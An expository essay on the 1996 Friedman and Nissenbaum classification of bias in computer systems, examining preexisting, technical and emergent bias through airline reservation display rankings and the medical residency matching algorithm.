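# The 1996 classification of bias in computer systems and how well it fits machine learning

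## What the 1996 paper meant by bias, and its three kinds

In their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman, then at Colby College, and Helen Nissenbaum, then at Princeton University, defined such bias and classified it by source. Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and build a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from how someone solved a technical problem. Emergent bias appears in use, typically once the knowledge, users or values around a system differ from what its designers assumed. The paper also helped found value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout the design of technology.

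Sorting bias by its source is meant to help people fix it. Suppose a loan program turns away people who would have repaid. Its owner might need to change the lender's policy, rewrite part of the code, or stop using the program in a town it never suited. If the classification works, identifying the kind of bias should narrow these options. Friedman and Nissenbaum developed the three kinds using programs whose rules people had written by hand. Researchers now apply them to systems that learn their rules from data, where it is less obvious that a bias has an identifiable source.

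### How values get into a program

The idea that technology can favour some people over others predates the 1996 paper. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that the design of a machine or structure can settle a question of power before anyone uses it. His best-known example is the overpasses on the Long Island parkways. He wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black passengers away from the beach. He added that designs can exclude people without anyone intending harm, since the buildings, buses and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life came mostly from long neglect.

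Historians dispute the story of Moses's bridges. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations in Robert Caro's biography of Moses and pointed out that American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* describes measurements by the planning historian Thomas Campanella, who compared 20 bridges on one of Moses's parkways with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. The measurements suggest that Moses built lower than was customary, but they don't show that the height kept anyone out, since buses were already barred. Winner's example of disabled travellers is safer, and it is more useful here because nobody intended to exclude them.

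The philosopher James Moor brought the idea to software. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he noted that most of what a computer does is invisible. People know what goes in and what comes out, but have only a dim idea of what happens in between. One result is what he called "invisible programming values". Moor compared writing a program to building a house. Many different houses would satisfy any specification, however detailed, and the builder has to decide everything it leaves open. A programmer hired to write an airline reservation service (Moor had American Airlines' Sabre in mind) must decide whether to list the airlines alphabetically, whether to show more than one at a time, and how far past the requested time to list flights. The client may never have thought about these choices, but the program will still embody some answer to each, and each answer is better for some airlines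 than for others.

Sometimes the programmers do not notice either. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could produce malfunctions that depended on one another, but not the simultaneous, independent malfunctions they faced in the accident. Moor counts this omission as a programming decision, even if an unconscious one, and notes that the simulator's keepers reprogrammed it shortly after the accident. Embedded values, in this sense, are the value judgements people build into a program when they choose how it works, whether or not they notice making them.

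Moor explains how a program can favour someone even though its specification doesn't require it. But every program has embedded values, so criticizing a particular program requires more than showing that it has them. It requires a test that most programs pass.

### The definition and its two conditions

Friedman and Nissenbaum use "bias" only for slants that matter morally, though in its widest sense the word covers any slant, such as a shopper's preference for unbruised fruit. They call a computer system biased when it both systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

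The paper's running example is an automated credit adviser. If the adviser turns down people who have consistently failed to pay their bills, it systematically discriminates against them, but it is not biased, because a lender has good reason to care about payment. The adviser is biased if it gives poor ratings to people for having ethnic surnames, which have nothing to do with creditworthiness.

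Suppose a random glitch corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, and the applicant's rating drops. Friedman and Nissenbaum accept that this person has suffered unfair discrimination, but they consider the system unreliable rather than biased. The glitch could have affected anybody, and if it happened again, it would be no more likely to affect this applicant or others of the same ethnicity than anyone else.

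For an error that is systematic but not unfair they turn to the Patriot, the American air defence missile of the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, contains the details. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds with registers only 24 bits long, which lost a little precision. The loss comes to about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and it accumulated for as long as the machine stayed on:

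- after 8 hours the clock was 0.0275 seconds out, and the area in which the radar looked for an incoming missile had moved by 55 metres;
- after 20 hours the error was 0.0687 seconds and the shift 137 metres, enough to put the target outside that area;
- after 100 hours the error was 0.3433 seconds and the shift 687 metres.

On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. The error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum leave it out of their analysis because they see no unfairness in it.

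That verdict needs some explanation, because the definition, read literally, might seem to cover the case. People under a battery that had run for four days got worse protection than people under one that had just restarted, and running time is no reason to protect anyone less. I think most readers would agree that the case is excluded because the error depended on how long the machine had been running and not on who the people were, so any other unit sleeping in that barracks would have been hit too.

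The glitch doesn't count as bias either, for a similar reason. In both cases, the question is whether the system puts particular people or groups in a worse position than others.

The definition depends mostly on the word "unreasonable", which it leaves to the reader's judgement. For example, payment records look like a fair ground for refusing credit, but if earlier lenders charged one group higher interest, its members will have missed more payments. Two careful people may then disagree about whether the record is still an appropriate ground. The definition makes clear what they disagree about but gives them no way to settle it.

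Statisticians use "bias" in a different, morally neutral sense, to mean a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. If θ is the true value and E[T] is the average that an estimator T would give over many samples, the bias of T is E[T] − θ. The Patriot's clock ran behind true time by a predictable amount, so it had an error of this statistical sort but no bias in the 1996 sense. A system can also be biased in the 1996 sense without being statistically biased. Suppose a model predicts, without systematic error, which applicants a prejudiced bank would have accepted. It has no statistical bias as a predictor of the bank's decisions, but a lender who uses it to choose customers has a biased system. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical study of bias in algorithms, credits the 1996 paper with separating the moral sense from the value-neutral one, and blames much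 of the bad temper in later arguments on people who use one word for several things. Below, "bias" without an adjective has the 1996 meaning.

### Seventeen systems and three kinds

Friedman and Nissenbaum derived their categories from examples rather than from a theory. They examined 17 computer systems from banking, commerce, computer science, education, medicine and law, most of which they knew from published accounts. They looked for instances of bias, described each by its source, and generalised the descriptions into categories. Then they tested the categories on further instances, in the same systems or in others, and refined them.

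Basing the categories on actual cases keeps them close to things that have gone wrong, but they may overlap or fail to cover every case. The paper also can't show how common each kind of bias is, because it draws on only seventeen systems, chosen largely because someone had written about them. The table lists the three kinds and their subtypes. Its examples come from the paper and are brief illustrations, not reports on named systems.

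| Kind | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Individual | A client writes personal racial prejudice into the specification for loan-approval software |
| Preexisting | Societal | Gender stereotypes in the wider culture lead developers to make educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls |
| Technical | Computer tools | A transplant database shows candidates a screen at a time, and those on the first screens get more matches |
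| Technical | Decontextualised algorithms | A take-off scheduler ranks waiting flights by the alphabetical order of the airlines |
| Technical | Random number generation | A flawed generator, which hospitals use to allot a scarce drug, favours people near the end of the database |
| Technical | Formalisation of human constructs | A legal expert system advises defendants on plea bargains as if the law needed no interpretation |
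| Emergent | New societal knowledge | An expert system for AIDS patients has no means of taking in new medical discoveries |
| Emergent | Mismatch with users: expertise | A bank puts a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read |
| Emergent | Mismatch with users: values | A mathematics game rewards competition, but its pupils come from a culture that prizes cooperation |

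Preexisting bias may enter a system on purpose or without anyone's knowledge. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a loan-advice program that marks down applicants from poor or high-crime neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. The client may want this, or a well-meaning designer may copy it from the way lenders already work. In either case the bias is preexisting because the prejudice would exist without the program.

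Technical bias is the most varied of the three kinds. Stinson calls it "a hodge-podge of examples", and a small screen and a legal expert system do have little in common as engineering. But in all the examples, bias can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Someone has to fit a long list on a small screen or turn a judgement into a number, and the solution happens to disadvantage some people more than others. The last subtype, turning human judgements into rules, is a borderline case because the people who do it usually bring their own view of the judgement.

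A system with emergent bias may have been fair to the people it was designed for. The bias arises later, when, for example, doctors learn something new or the system reaches different users. Friedman and Nissenbaum expect user interfaces to be especially prone to emergent bias, because designers fit an interface to the abilities and habits of the users they have in mind.

The philosopher Philip Brey read an earlier version of the classification. In *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*, Brey (1998) called it revealing and well supported, and helpful above all for locating the phase of design at which a bias enters. He also noted that it sorts biases by cause, whereas he was interested in their effects, such as whether a system excludes some users altogether or is slower, harder or riskier for them to use. Biases with different causes can have the same effect. Someone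 who cannot use a cash machine has the same difficulty whether the bank wanted to keep such customers away, the screen was too small for clear instructions, or the bank moved the machine from a different neighbourhood. Whoever has to fix the problem needs to know which of these caused it.

### Bias belongs to a system in use

Friedman and Nissenbaum ascribe bias to systems in use, including when they ask that freedom from bias count as a criterion of quality alongside reliability and accuracy. This follows from the definition, because a program can deny people a good they want only when it is used in a setting where its output decides who gets that good.

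Whether sorting people alphabetically harms anyone depends on the setting. Stinson reports that in 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose names began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The first letter of a surname had become a proxy for ethnicity, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for another. In US census data, 6.8 per cent of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. Stinson also once supervised a university mathematics exam in a hall set aside for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with names beginning with Z were Asian. The rule sorted students by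 ethnicity in much the same way, but it harmed no one because the hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others.

The bias that affected the Toronto pupils is harder to classify. The paper uses alphabetical order to illustrate a decontextualised algorithm, which makes the bias technical. But the rule would have been harmless if the teachers had arrived on time, and a bias that appears when circumstances depart from the plan looks emergent. The boards could have addressed the technical bias by filling the classes in random order, or the emergent bias by opening no classes until every class had a teacher. Either repair would have worked, but correcting the data would not have, because the names were accurate.

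Brey concluded that an artefact has political properties only relative to the society around it, so one can change either the artefact or the society. In his example, Winner's bridges, one could redesign the bridges, redistribute income, or build lower buses.

### A remedy for each kind

In the 1996 paper, Friedman and Nissenbaum address most of their remedies to designers. To counter preexisting bias, they advise designers to examine the specification while still negotiating it with the client, and to learn which biases are common in the world, such as those concerning class, gender, literacy, handedness or disability. Some fixes are simple, such as letting left-handed people switch the layout, or marking information by brightness as well as hue so that colour-blind people can read it. They also advise designers to look for groups of users they might otherwise overlook and to include members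 of those groups in field tests.

"Bias in Computer Systems" advises designers to limit technical bias by imagining how the algorithm and interface will affect people in use. This applies even to the order of a list. Alphabetical order makes an entry easy to find, while random order gives every entry the same chance of coming first, and the designer has to decide which matters more in each case.

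Designers cannot foresee every use of a system, so "Bias in Computer Systems" makes three suggestions for dealing with emergent bias. Designers should plan for reasonably likely uses. Where they cannot make a system fit for wider use, they should state its limits prominently, for example on an opening screen warning that only experts should rely on the program. When circumstances change, the people who run the system should change it too.

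Most of this comes down to imagining the people the system will affect, and the kinds differ mainly in when a designer should do so: when writing the specification, during the technical work, or for as long as anyone uses the system. Knowing this is useful, but it isn't enough to work out what to change. A designer who discovers redlining in a specification has traced the bias to the lender, and can refuse to write the rule, but may not be able to make the lender give it up.

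### Written programs and learned systems

All this advice assumes that a designer decides what the program does. That is broadly true of a program written by hand. If the credit adviser deducts points for certain surnames, a reviewer with access can find the line of code responsible. A learned system gets its behaviour from being trained on data. People choose the data, such as records of past loans, and the label, which is the recorded outcome to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. They also choose the objective, a numerical measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the tests the system must pass before anyone uses it. Training then adjusts the system's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. Nobody writes a rule about surnames, and deleting the surname column may not help, because a postcode and a shopping history can together serve as a proxy for the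 same thing. In 1985 Moor described a related difficulty, which he called invisible complex calculation. His example was the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which took more than a thousand hours of machine time. Anyone could read the program and check any one step, but nobody could check them all. Even a reviewer who can read every number in a learned credit adviser will usually have to test it on applicants who differ in little but surname and see whom it turns down.

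## Airline reservation systems: Sabre and Apollo

Friedman and Nissenbaum open their 1996 paper with Sabre and Apollo, two systems that travel agents used to find and book flights. American Airlines owned Sabre and United Airlines owned Apollo. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) put their joint share at about 70 per cent of the domestic revenue that US travel agents booked. Moor had used Sabre to show how much a specification leaves to the programmer, but American deliberately chose the order in which Sabre listed flights. Regulators, auditors and courts examined these systems for about twenty years, so the evidence about where the bias came from is unusually good.

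American Airlines began work on Sabre with IBM in 1951 and launched it in 1960, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), a paper on detecting discrimination by online platforms. In the mid-1970s the airlines discussed a joint system for travel agents. American and United left the joint committee and each developed its own system, according to *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), which grew out of an antitrust suit against the two airlines. Both systems also listed rival airlines' flights. A system that listed only its owner's flights would have been of little use to travel agents, because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system, the Seventh Circuit explained in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985).

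### From a query to a ranked list

An agent typed in two cities and a preferred time. The system selected possible flights from its database, ranked them and displayed the list. According to *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988), GAO testimony to Congress, systems usually ranked nonstop flights above flights with a stop, flights without a change of plane above connections, and departures near the requested time above others.

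The list was often too long for one screen, and the agent had to call up another to see more. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) gives about seven lines per screen, the appeals court counted eight flights, and Friedman and Nissenbaum give two to five options. All three figures may be right, because a connecting itinerary can take one line for each flight.

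Friedman and Nissenbaum report that agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen. That figure alone can't show that position sells tickets, because a good ranking puts the most suitable flights first. The Department of Transportation separated the two effects, at least in principle. It accepted that the first flight often sold best because it suited the customer best, but found that a flight also gained bookings merely from being higher up. American's staff had learned the same thing, according to Sandvig and colleagues: agents tended to choose the first flight even when it was not the best answer to their query. (The order of the candidates can also change which job applicant a language model prefers.)

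### Six flights and two screens

A simple ranking rule can change where a rival's flights appear, as this invented example shows. Suppose a travel agent searches for flights between two cities with no direct service. The system finds six connections and shows four per screen. It ranks them by journey time, but adds 60 minutes if the passenger has to change airlines. Airline A owns the system, B is another large airline, and C and D are small ones.

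| Airlines | Journey in minutes | Penalty | Score | Place without penalty | Place with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then A | 310 | 60 | 370 | 1 | 5 |
| A, then A | 320 | 0 | 320 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then A | 345 | 0 | 345 | 3 | 2 |
| B, then B | 350 | 0 | 350 | 4 | 3 |
| A, then A | 365 | 0 | 365 | 5 | 4 |
| D, then B | 395 | 60 | 455 | 6 | 6 |

The fastest connection drops from first place to the second screen, and a connection that takes 55 minutes longer moves onto the first screen. Any penalty of more than 55 minutes would have this effect. If 90 of every 100 bookings come from the first screen, the fastest and slowest connections now share the other ten.

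The rule does not mention A. It also helps B, because B too carries its passengers all the way, and it hurts C even though A flies half of C's journey. Listing every single-carrier connection ahead of every connection that involves more than one carrier has the same effect as a penalty with no upper limit.

### Favouring the owner by name

Before 1984, GAO reported, airlines that owned reservation systems could have them list their own flights first. The Seventh Circuit described one method with a hypothetical case. A customer wants to leave Denver for New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. United's system, Apollo, adds 30 minutes to competitors' departure times when it ranks flights, so United's flight comes first. The screen still shows the true times, and an alert agent will notice them. But many customers don't care about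 25 minutes, and if the penalty moves Frontier's flight to the next screen, the agent may never look at it.

American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that displaying American's flights preferentially, and so gaining market share, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created Sabre. Sandvig and colleagues, who take the quotation from a 1996 history by Thomas Petzinger, call this position "Crandall's complaint", asking why anyone would pay for an expensive algorithm if they were not allowed to bias it in their own favour.

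Crandall had a point, since few people would call a supermarket biased in the 1996 sense for putting its own brand at eye level. But a brand that dislikes its place on the shelf can look for another shop, and airlines mostly had no alternative. Rezendes reported that Sabre had 91 per cent of the reservation-system market in Dallas and Apollo had 76 per cent in Denver, each its owner's hub. In 1984 Continental Airlines refused to pay the fees of PARS, one of the smaller systems, and lost so much revenue that it resumed paying after six weeks. Travellers were in no better position, because they relied on the agent's advice and usually never saw the screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum stress the travellers' position, since people who hire an independent agent have good reason to think they are hearing about their real options.

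The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, issued rules in July 1984 that took effect that November. They prohibited reservation systems from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. They also required operators to tell anyone who asked which criteria their systems used and how much weight each received. The Seventh Circuit upheld the rules in 1985, noting an exception that allowed bias against certain foreign airlines.

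### What the owners did next

The ban covered only each system's principal display, so some owners created secondary displays that kept the old bias. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, first persuaded the owners to stop offering these displays and then prohibited them in 1992.

An owner could also use a subtler method that was harder to prohibit, choosing criteria that named no airline but suited its own network. The large owners ran hub-and-spoke networks, in which most passengers fly to a central airport and change there to another flight of the same airline. A preference for single-carrier connections, which the industry called on-line connections, suited these networks well. It also suited other hub airlines, but it hurt small airlines whose passengers had to continue on another airline.

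In the early 1990s American Airlines asked the regulator to make other reservation systems give less weight to total travel time when ranking flights. American's internal papers revealed its motive, showing that this criterion tended to give its own flights a poorer position.

Apollo's owners also benefited from ranking flights by how close their departure was to the time a customer requested. Apollo gave this so much weight that connections at the right hour often ranked above later flights that required no change of plane. This favoured United and US Airways, two of Apollo's owners, which offered many connections throughout the day. Alaska Airlines, which ran no hubs, estimated that the new displays could cost it $15 million a year. The travel agents' trade association complained that its members should not have to search five screens for a convenient one-stop flight.

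The 1984 ban seems to have removed only part of the owners' advantage. Rezendes cited the owners' own analyses, in which owning a system raised an airline's revenue by 9 to 24 per cent before the ban and by 9 to 15 per cent afterwards. The Department's estimate for the later period was 12 to 40 per cent. These estimates are rough and include every benefit of ownership. The Department attributed the remaining gain partly to a "halo effect", meaning the goodwill between an owner and the agents who used its system.

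Another part of the owners' advantage probably came from the way the systems worked. GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) accepted that bias in the order of flights had virtually disappeared, but described an "architectural bias". Sabre and Apollo shared hardware, software and data with their main owners' internal booking systems. An agent could get a seat assignment on the owner's flight at once, but might wait minutes or hours for another airline's computer to confirm one. For some functions, the system assumed the owner if the agent did not specify an airline. Programmers could easily change that default, but the delays were harder to remove because messages to other airlines had to travel over outside lines and through translation software. Some critics wanted the owners to separate their internal systems from Sabre and Apollo altogether.

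### The 1997 rule on single-carrier connections

By the mid-1990s the Department of Transportation had to decide whether an apparently neutral criterion could be unfair. In its 1992 review it had continued to allow the preference for single-carrier connections, partly because travellers generally liked them and no American airline had asked for a ban. Then Frontier Airlines complained about Apollo. Frontier flew jets to Denver, where many passengers continued on United. A commuter airline flew propeller planes on some of the same routes under United's flight code. Apollo treated the commuter's connections with United as single-carrier connections and ranked them above Frontier's. The shared code served as a proxy for convenience, even though the commuter's planes were slower.

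A travel agent searching Apollo for a flight from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m. would see seventeen single-carrier connections before one that combined American and Reno Air flights. That connection arrived earlier than all seventeen, and more than four hours earlier than nine of them. With seven lines per screen, it could appear on the third screen at the earliest.

The Department again conceded that travellers usually prefer to stay with one airline, but answered that a good ranking already reflects this. An airline usually times its own flights to connect, so its connections tend to be quick, and a ranking by travel time will tend to put them near the top. A separate preference for single-airline connections partly counts the same advantage twice, and it also promotes slow ones.

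From February 1998, each system had to offer at least one display without the preference, and that display had to be as useful as any other. The Department also required every display either to make significant use of total travel time in selecting flights or to rank flights without a change of plane above connections. The owners objected that competition for travel agents already kept the displays unbiased. *Beneficent Bias* (Boudreaux et al., 1992) had also argued against regulating the systems. The Department found little evidence for the owners' argument, since the travel agents' own association had been complaining about Apollo for years.

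The remedy for the single-carrier preference was fairly weak, though, because the display without it did not have to be the one that agents saw first. Elsewhere in the same document, the Department rejected the argument that agents could easily switch displays, saying that busy agents often don't take the extra step.

### The paper's example against the record

Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate the preference for connections on the same airline with a traveller who flies American from Phoenix to New York and changes planes there for London. They write that Sabre and Apollo would rank a British airline's flight to London below American's, although the traveller has to change planes and go through customs in either case. The preference therefore works against foreign airlines with few routes inside the United States. Friedman and Nissenbaum rely on press reports from 1988 for this example.

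The official record supports only part of the account. According to the Department of Transportation, none of Sabre's displays used the preference when the Department reviewed them in the early 1990s. By 1996, all of Sabre's displays for flights within North America used it, but its display for overseas flights, which would have covered a journey from Phoenix to London, did not. The record does not show what Sabre did in 1988, so the press reports may have been accurate when they appeared. The example correctly explains how the preference could harm a foreign airline, but it does not reliably describe Sabre in 1996, when the paper came out.

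The discrepancy also gives evidence about the source of the bias. Sabre ran with the preference in some years and on some routes, and without it in others. The agents' screens were small throughout, so screen size did not force American's subsidiary to add the preference.

### The end of the rules, and the rules today

In January 2004, the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules expire and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July. The main reason was that every American airline that had controlled a system had sold its stake, and the airlines' control had always been the chief justification for the rules. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Justice thought that the rules against display bias had achieved their goals, but did not think the same of many of the other rules.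 The Department of Transportation saw one remaining danger, which was that a system with no airline owner could still sell an airline a better position in its display.

The United States returned to the subject with the Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016), which announced a ban on undisclosed bias in displays that cover several airlines, including those on websites. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a system may again favour an airline by name, as long as a notice at the top of every page of results tells the user so. It must also display most prominently the flights that best fit the user's chosen criteria, such as the lowest fare. The duty to disclose extends to factors "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity", which might include a preference for single-carrier connections, but the text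 gives no examples that would settle this.

The European Union has had a code of conduct for reservation systems since 1989 and revised it in 2009. An evaluation in 2020 found that neutral displays still mattered because travel agents continued to rely on the systems, especially for business trips. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on multimodal booking* (2026), which would replace the code and cover air, rail, road and water travel. It would set mandatory ranking criteria, which American regulators had always been reluctant to do. It would also prohibit platforms from favouring their own services and allow advertisements only under certain conditions. Smaller companies would be exempt. The proposal was at its first reading in June, according to BILL (2026), a legislative tracker, and the 2009 code applies until a new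 law replaces it.

### Which kind of bias was it?

Friedman and Nissenbaum use airline reservations to illustrate technical bias. A small screen shows only a few flights at a time, so the ranking becomes critical, and any ranking that systematically puts some airlines on later screens produces technical bias. Screen size explains why a low position did so much damage, but not why Frontier was ranked low and United high. Larger monitors would have helped Frontier a little, but United's flights would still have come first. The slow seat confirmations that GAO described fit technical bias better, since they came from the way the computers were connected.

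The paper also gives a hypothetical example of emergent bias. A group of domestic airlines builds a system that gives preference to single-carrier connections, which treats them all fairly. Later, international airlines join, and the same rule puts them at a disadvantage. The program has not changed, but it now covers airlines that its designers did not have in mind.

Yet the bias that Crandall defended looks preexisting. American already wanted to fill its own seats before Sabre reached travel agents, and it built that aim into the ranking. If so, identical code producing identical screens could belong to any of the three kinds. A ranking penalty for connections that change airlines is preexisting bias if the owner chose it to favour its own network, technical bias if an engineer adopted it as a crude measure of convenience, and emergent bias if it was fair until new airlines joined.

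The distinction between preexisting and technical bias depends on where a preference came from, which need not involve intention. A designer who copies a lender's habits, for example, can bring preexisting bias into a system without anyone noticing. But when an owner and an honest engineer would write the same rule, only their reasons can show which kind of bias it is, and outsiders rarely have documents like American's internal papers.

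Regulators mostly did not have to establish the system owner's motives. The 1984 rule banned a criterion, and the 1997 rule required displays with certain features. In 1996 the Department of Transportation also proposed a rule that came close to a test of motive. It would have required every ranking to be rationally related to travellers' preferences, and the Department expected to enforce it only where the criteria also appeared designed to favour the owner. Several airlines called the proposal too vague, and the Department postponed it.

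Knowing the source of the bias would still have helped predict whether a repair would last. If the source had been one badly chosen criterion, removing it should have been enough. But the source was the owner's interest, so each ban left the owner with a reason to look for a substitute, and the secondary displays and new criteria followed. The remedy for that was to make the airlines sell their systems. According to GAO, two bills before Congress in 1991 would have required this, but the airlines kept the systems for years afterwards and eventually sold them anyway.

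Selling a reservation system removes only that owner's incentive to bias it. American, which once owned Sabre, has since sued it over a new display for travel agents, alleging that Sabre gives Delta an advantage, according to *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* on the airline blog Cranky Flier.

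## Matching new doctors to hospitals

Another of Friedman and Nissenbaum's main cases is the computer program that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Two researchers later reran old assignments under a different rule, so there is good evidence of how many people the program's best-known bias affected, as well as where it came from.

Medical graduates in the United States must train as residents, usually for three to seven years, before they can practise independently, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a staff report that is very critical of the matching system. After applying to residency programs and attending interviews, applicants rank the programs where they would work, and programs rank the applicants they would take. Both send their lists to the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a nonprofit whose algorithm assigns applicants to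 programs, and both must accept the result. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 positions, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026).

Friedman and Nissenbaum considered three complaints about the algorithm. They judged that it favoured hospitals over students, which they called a preexisting bias, and that it disadvantaged married couples, which they called an emergent bias. They accepted that rural hospitals did badly, but did not think this was bias.

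### From telegrams to a clearing house

Hospitals used to hire new doctors directly and competed by making offers earlier than their rivals. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) reports that by 1944 hospitals were making offers two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this race in 1945 by refusing to release transcripts early, but then hospitals began to press students for quick answers. A student with an offer from a third-choice hospital wanted to wait to hear from the second choice, while the hospital wanted a decision before its other candidates accepted jobs elsewhere. Students had ten days to decide in 1945, but by 1949 the hospitals' association was rejecting even a twelve-hour wait as too long.

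Medical organisations then proposed a central clearing house and held a trial run. Students objected to its algorithm because anyone who ranked an ambitious choice highly risked losing a realistic one. The organisers used a new algorithm for the first real match, in 1951–52.

Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, attribute the clearing house's long life to the stability of its matchings. A matching is stable if no applicant and program who are not matched to each other would both prefer to be. The program would have to prefer the applicant to someone it already has or to an empty position. Such a pair would have a reason to make a private deal. Some regions of Britain's National Health Service tried algorithms that produced unstable matchings, and most of those algorithms failed.

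### Two students and two programs

More than one matching can be stable, and which one an algorithm finds depends on who makes the offers. In the procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, everyone on one side makes an offer to their first choice. Each recipient holds the best offer so far and rejects the rest. Those rejected then try their next choice, and the matches become final only when the offers stop.

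Friedman and Nissenbaum take their example from a 1981 article by Kevin Jon Williams and colleagues. Each program has one position.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student I | Program A | Program B |
| Student II | Program B | Program A |
| Program A | Student II | Student I |
| Program B | Student I | Student II |

If the programs propose, A makes an offer to Student II and B makes one to Student I. Each student holds their only offer, and the procedure ends. Both programs get their first choice and both students get their second. The result is stable because each student would rather be at the other program, but that program prefers the student it already has.

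If the students propose, Student I applies to A and Student II applies to B. Each program receives only one application and holds it. Both students get their first choice and both programs get their second. This matching is also stable, because neither student wants to move.

In larger markets too, everyone on the proposing side gets the best partner they could have in any stable matching, as long as there are no couples or other links between jobs.

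When programs propose, a student can sometimes gain by hiding a preference. Suppose Student I lists only Program A. B's offer to Student I now fails, so B turns to Student II, who prefers B and gives up A's offer. A then makes an offer to Student I, who gets their first choice by leaving out their second. This is risky, because if Student II had also preferred A, Student I would have ended up with no job. When applicants propose in a simple market, no applicant can gain by submitting a dishonest list.

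### Why the hospitals made the offers

In the NRMP's algorithm, programs mostly proposed to students. Friedman and Nissenbaum called the resulting bias preexisting because the algorithm copied the earlier admissions process, in which hospitals made offers and students answered them. The NRMP's defenders gave much the same history, according to Roth and Peranson, but did not consider it a criticism.

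According to the House Judiciary Committee, however, the algorithm that replaced the trial version came from the students. They called it the Boston Pool Plan and voted en masse against using the original. They wanted to protect students who ranked honestly, and their plan removed the worst penalty for ranking ambitiously, but hospitals kept the advantage of proposing. The students may simply have kept the custom they knew. That would still be preexisting bias, but it would be wrong to infer that hospitals had written the rule to benefit themselves.

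Custom also can't fully explain why the rule lasted until 1997. In 1975 Gale asked the NRMP about its algorithm, and its consultant Elliott Peranson replied that the algorithm produced the best stable result for hospitals. This account comes from The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3*, a blog post that sides with the critics. Williams, then a medical student, noticed the same thing when he worked through an example in the NRMP's directory. After he and his colleagues published their criticism in 1981, the NRMP removed the example and the detailed description of the algorithm from its material for students. Williams published a longer attack in 1995, and student groups and consumer advocates joined the criticism.

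By then, the NRMP had known of the advantage for twenty years and kept it. Calling the bias preexisting explains how it entered the algorithm, but a reformer in 1990 would have faced an organisation that did not want to change it.

### Fewer than one applicant in a thousand

The NRMP asked Roth and Peranson to find out how much it mattered whether applicants or programs proposed. Peranson had argued the NRMP's side in the 1995 exchange, and Roth had studied the match for years, but their method left little room for their opinions to affect the results. They designed an algorithm in which applicants propose, ran it on the lists that every applicant and program had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, and compared the results with the original matches.

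The new algorithm had to handle four complications:

- couples who want two jobs near each other;
- applicants for second-year positions who also need a first-year position;
- programs that pass unfilled positions to other programs;
- programs that want an even or odd number of residents.

When jobs are linked in these ways, there may be no stable matching that is best for everyone on one side, so the theory of simple markets was not enough to settle the matter.

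The change affected fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants and about 0.5 per cent of programs. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) gives a fuller account, including the yearly counts.

| Year | Applicants | Different match | Better with applicants proposing | Worse with applicants proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
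| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Over the five years, 91 of about 111,000 applicants would have had a different match, and 26 of those would have done worse. Because of the complications, an applicant could do worse under a change meant to help applicants. Someone who moves up to a first choice may now also need a separate first-year position, and may take it from another applicant, who then has to go further down their own list.

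Roth and Peranson found that the gap is small because applicants tend to agree about which programs are best, and programs tend to agree about which applicants are best. If everyone agreed completely, there would be only one stable matching, with the best applicants at the best program, the next best at the second program, and so on. The example of two students depends on disagreement, since each program most wants the student who prefers the other program.

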